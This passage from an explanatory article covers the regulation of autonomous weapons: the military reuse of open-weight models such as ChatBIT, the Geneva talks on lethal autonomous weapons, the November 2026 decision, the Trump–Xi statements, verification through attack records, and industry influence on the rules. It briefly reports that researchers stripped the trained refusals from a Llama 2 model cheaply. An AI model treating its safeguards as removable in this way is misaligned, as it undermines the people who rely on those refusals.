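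A company that publishes a model's weights cannot later cut off access for people who have downloaded them. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT from one of Meta's Llama models. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 military dialogues, a small number for such a model, to answer questions and help with intelligence work. Meta's policy prohibited military use. The company said the work was unauthorized and that one outdated model hardly mattered, but it could not stop the researchers by closing an account and had little prospect of suing a Chinese military institute.

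The developer of an open-weight model cannot refuse a particular use, because users run private copies and the developer never sees their requests. Refusals trained into the weights are also easy to remove. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used a single graphics chip and less than $200 to remove almost all the refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model. The developer cannot recall the copies either. Swissinfo noted that people can distribute AI software by email, which makes it hard to monitor.

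The same applies to the small vision programs that are much closer to what drones use. Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a popular open program that finds objects in images. In 2020 he said he had stopped doing computer vision research, partly because of its military applications, but this had no effect on the copies of YOLO already in circulation.

Armed forces can have good reasons to want an open model. An army that runs its own copy doesn't have to fear that a foreign company will switch it off during a war, which is especially important for small countries that cannot train their own models. Trump's June order demanded the same independence from American suppliers. Commanders can still withdraw an open model from service, so using one weakens only the supplier's ability to shut it down.

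Open weights also undermine companies' use of the race argument to justify their military work. A few days after the ChatBIT report, Meta gave American national security agencies an exception to its ban on military use. But a model that anyone can download gives the United States no lasting lead over China, whatever the licence permits. Wanting one's own country to stay ahead is a reason to keep the best weights secret, so a developer that publishes them needs a different argument, such as the benefits of open research.

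### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. They meet in Geneva, at first informally and since 2017 in a group of government experts. States add protocols to the convention for particular weapons, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. In 1995 they added a protocol banning blinding lasers, which people often cite as an example of states outlawing a weapon before any army used it. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

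Most supporters of new rules want a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Switzerland (2024) saw "strong value" in this two-tier approach. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour nobody can adequately predict. In its working paper for the final session of the expert group, the ICRC (2026) also proposed restricting all others to targeting objects that are military "by nature". This would include tanks but exclude petrol stations, which become lawful targets only because of their use or location.

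Under these rules, a navy could keep its automatic anti-missile guns. Russia could not lawfully send a drone to find propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, and the instruction near Bakhmut to attack everything in the area would also be illegal because it covered soldiers. A drone that hunts military trucks in an empty field might still be lawful if it met the other limits.

China's position looks similar but would prohibit much less. In a 2022 paper for the talks, China listed five characteristics of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, including that nobody could terminate them, that their effects were indiscriminate, and that they could learn and expand their functions. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, a timer that ends the mission after 20 minutes might be enough to exempt it. The Zaporizhzhia drone might also be exempt, because nothing suggests that it kept learning.

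In 2023 states told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A draft discussed in March 2026 included "context appropriate human judgment and control" (Al-Monitor, 2026). The experts adopted their elements by consensus on 4 September, after American and Russian representatives had deleted or weakened widely supported provisions. A person familiar with the talks called this "death by a thousand paper cuts" in the Washington Post, as quoted in Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026).

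The elements still include several measures for controlling the weapons. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the official documents, lists the main ones. States should operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command and limit the types of target, the duration and the area. They should guard against automation bias and, as far as feasible, make sure that people can stop or disable a weapon. But the elements are not binding, and a designer could argue that a recall channel is not "feasible" because it would be too heavy or too easy to detect.

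EJIL: Talk! pointed out that the experts' broad description of an autonomous weapon could also require states to legally review software that is merely capable of feeding a targeting cycle. Such software might include a general-purpose model on a military network.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, called on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The vote could not force the review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, to agree.

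Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty and wanted a draft protocol by the end of 2027. The United States wanted a voluntary text, arguing that states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about speed is reasonable, since a protocol can take years to enter into force. But a state can also drop a voluntary rule quickly, and is most likely to do so in a war.

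Russia argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) described this as the central legal dispute, because most participating governments think the laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. Russia also objected to the agenda and to the presence of observers, including the European Union, so much of the week's work took place informally.

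The states reached a decision at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, though some documents give the date as 20 November, the last scheduled day. The expert group must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without prejudging its nature. Its report, due in 2028, must recommend whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol. According to Løvold, Russia had refused the word "negotiate".

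| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| The seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

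The decision goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, because the experts now have to write the instrument itself instead of listing elements for one. Their first session begins on 1 March 2027. But any state can still block the text, the recommendation on its status or its adoption. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue", as KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reported.

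‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’ (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules, as had Russia and the United States. France proposed combining mandatory and voluntary rules in one text, and Germany preferred a looser "international instrument" to a legally binding protocol.

The number of states that support a treaty also depends on what counts as support. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, while Løvold put support for a new treaty at 130 countries. The 163 votes in October were for a non-binding resolution. A government can vote for such a resolution and still want weak rules when treaty drafting begins.

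Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one among themselves outside the CCW. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for this. States did the same for anti-personnel mines in 1997, after the CCW had produced only limited rules. A separate treaty could be stricter, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. Several European countries have recently left the mine treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined it, and decided that being the only side to show restraint had become too dangerous.

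### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and their governments described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

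Even if it were put in writing, Bessent's version would leave unclear what counts as involvement. An officer who approves a target in two seconds is "involved" in the decision, and so is a commander who launches a drone to hunt for targets for an hour. China's phrase is broader and does not mention weapons, so it could refer mainly to civilian AI.

Two years earlier in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a narrower but firmer agreement that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was not a treaty either, but both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting, so each could quote the other's words back to it. The Shenzhen talks may still have been useful. If both leaders fear losing control of their weapons, hearing the other admit it could make each think it less likely that its rival has removed the human check. But a statement that only one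 government has made publicly is much less reassuring.

### How inspectors could check software

Under the nuclear arms treaties, American and Russian inspectors could count missiles and look at warheads. Autonomy is much harder to inspect because a software update can, within hours, let a drone find and attack targets without the human approval it needed before. An inspector could read the code during a visit but could not know what the army would install later. States would also resist showing their code to a rival, who might learn how to fool the drone.

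Inspectors could look for physical signs, such as an antenna. A drone without one cannot receive an order to stop. But an antenna shows only that someone could send such an order, and a drone with a working radio may still select its own targets.

Records of each attack may be more useful. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that weapons should store evidence of each human decision to attack, and that armies should hand over a digital fingerprint of each record when they create the record. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the record's contents, but it would no longer match if someone later changed the record. After a suspicious attack, investigators could ask for the original record and check it against the fingerprint.

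If an army's records were complete, inspectors could learn a lot from a small sample. Suppose 1% of the army's attacks had no human approval. Inspectors who checked 69 randomly chosen records would have a 50% chance of finding at least one of these attacks, which is the detection rate at which cheating stops being worthwhile in the game above. With 300 records, they would have a 95% chance. But an army that wanted to cheat would leave the illegal attacks out of its records. Investigators might catch this by matching wrecks and craters to the records, but they would need access to the battlefield. Even complete records would not show whether the person who pressed "approve" had thought about the decision.

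Investigators have had trouble establishing even that autonomous weapons exist. Swissinfo reported that the UN and the ICRC, at a press briefing before the November conference, could not confirm that anyone had ever used one, although Ukrainian investigators had published their evidence on Zaporizhzhia. Those investigators were lucky that the Russians had not encrypted the drone's code. A treaty could make such evidence easier to get by requiring states to preserve records and allow an outside inquiry after civilians die.

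A treaty can work despite poor verification, but the record is mixed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The ban on blinding lasers also has no inspections, but armies have largely respected it, perhaps because such lasers were never very useful to them. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might work in the same way if armies came to see such weapons as both shameful and unreliable. A limit on drones that hunt vehicles would be harder to enforce, because their military value is greater and a small software change could break the rule.

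### Companies and the writing of the rules

Governments that try to write rules for these systems will need help from the companies that build them. *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warns that such help can turn into undue influence over policies and technical standards. States have insisted that decisions should remain their "sole prerogative", but Blanchard and Bruun argue that formal control does not guarantee independent decisions if officials cannot judge what companies tell them.

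This could happen with the duty to make weapons stoppable "as far as feasible". To apply it, officials would have to know how much a jam-resistant recall channel costs and weighs, and how often it fails. The people best placed to answer may work for a company that sells drones without one. Even their honest answers might describe only what is feasible for their own product. Governments could reduce the problem by testing drones themselves and by publishing what companies submit, with military secrets removed.

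Companies do not always push for looser rules. Anthropic wanted a limit that the Pentagon did not want. Engineers who know how a model fails can also make a rule more realistic. But a strict rule can benefit a large company if it can afford the tests the rule requires and its smaller competitors cannot.

The first international discussion of many products that AI developers sell to armed forces may take place outside the weapons talks. A separate UN committee resolution of 30 October set up dialogues on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. These can cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets, even when a person decides on the strike. States have not agreed on what the dialogues should produce, so companies that take part early could influence which problems governments regulate and how.
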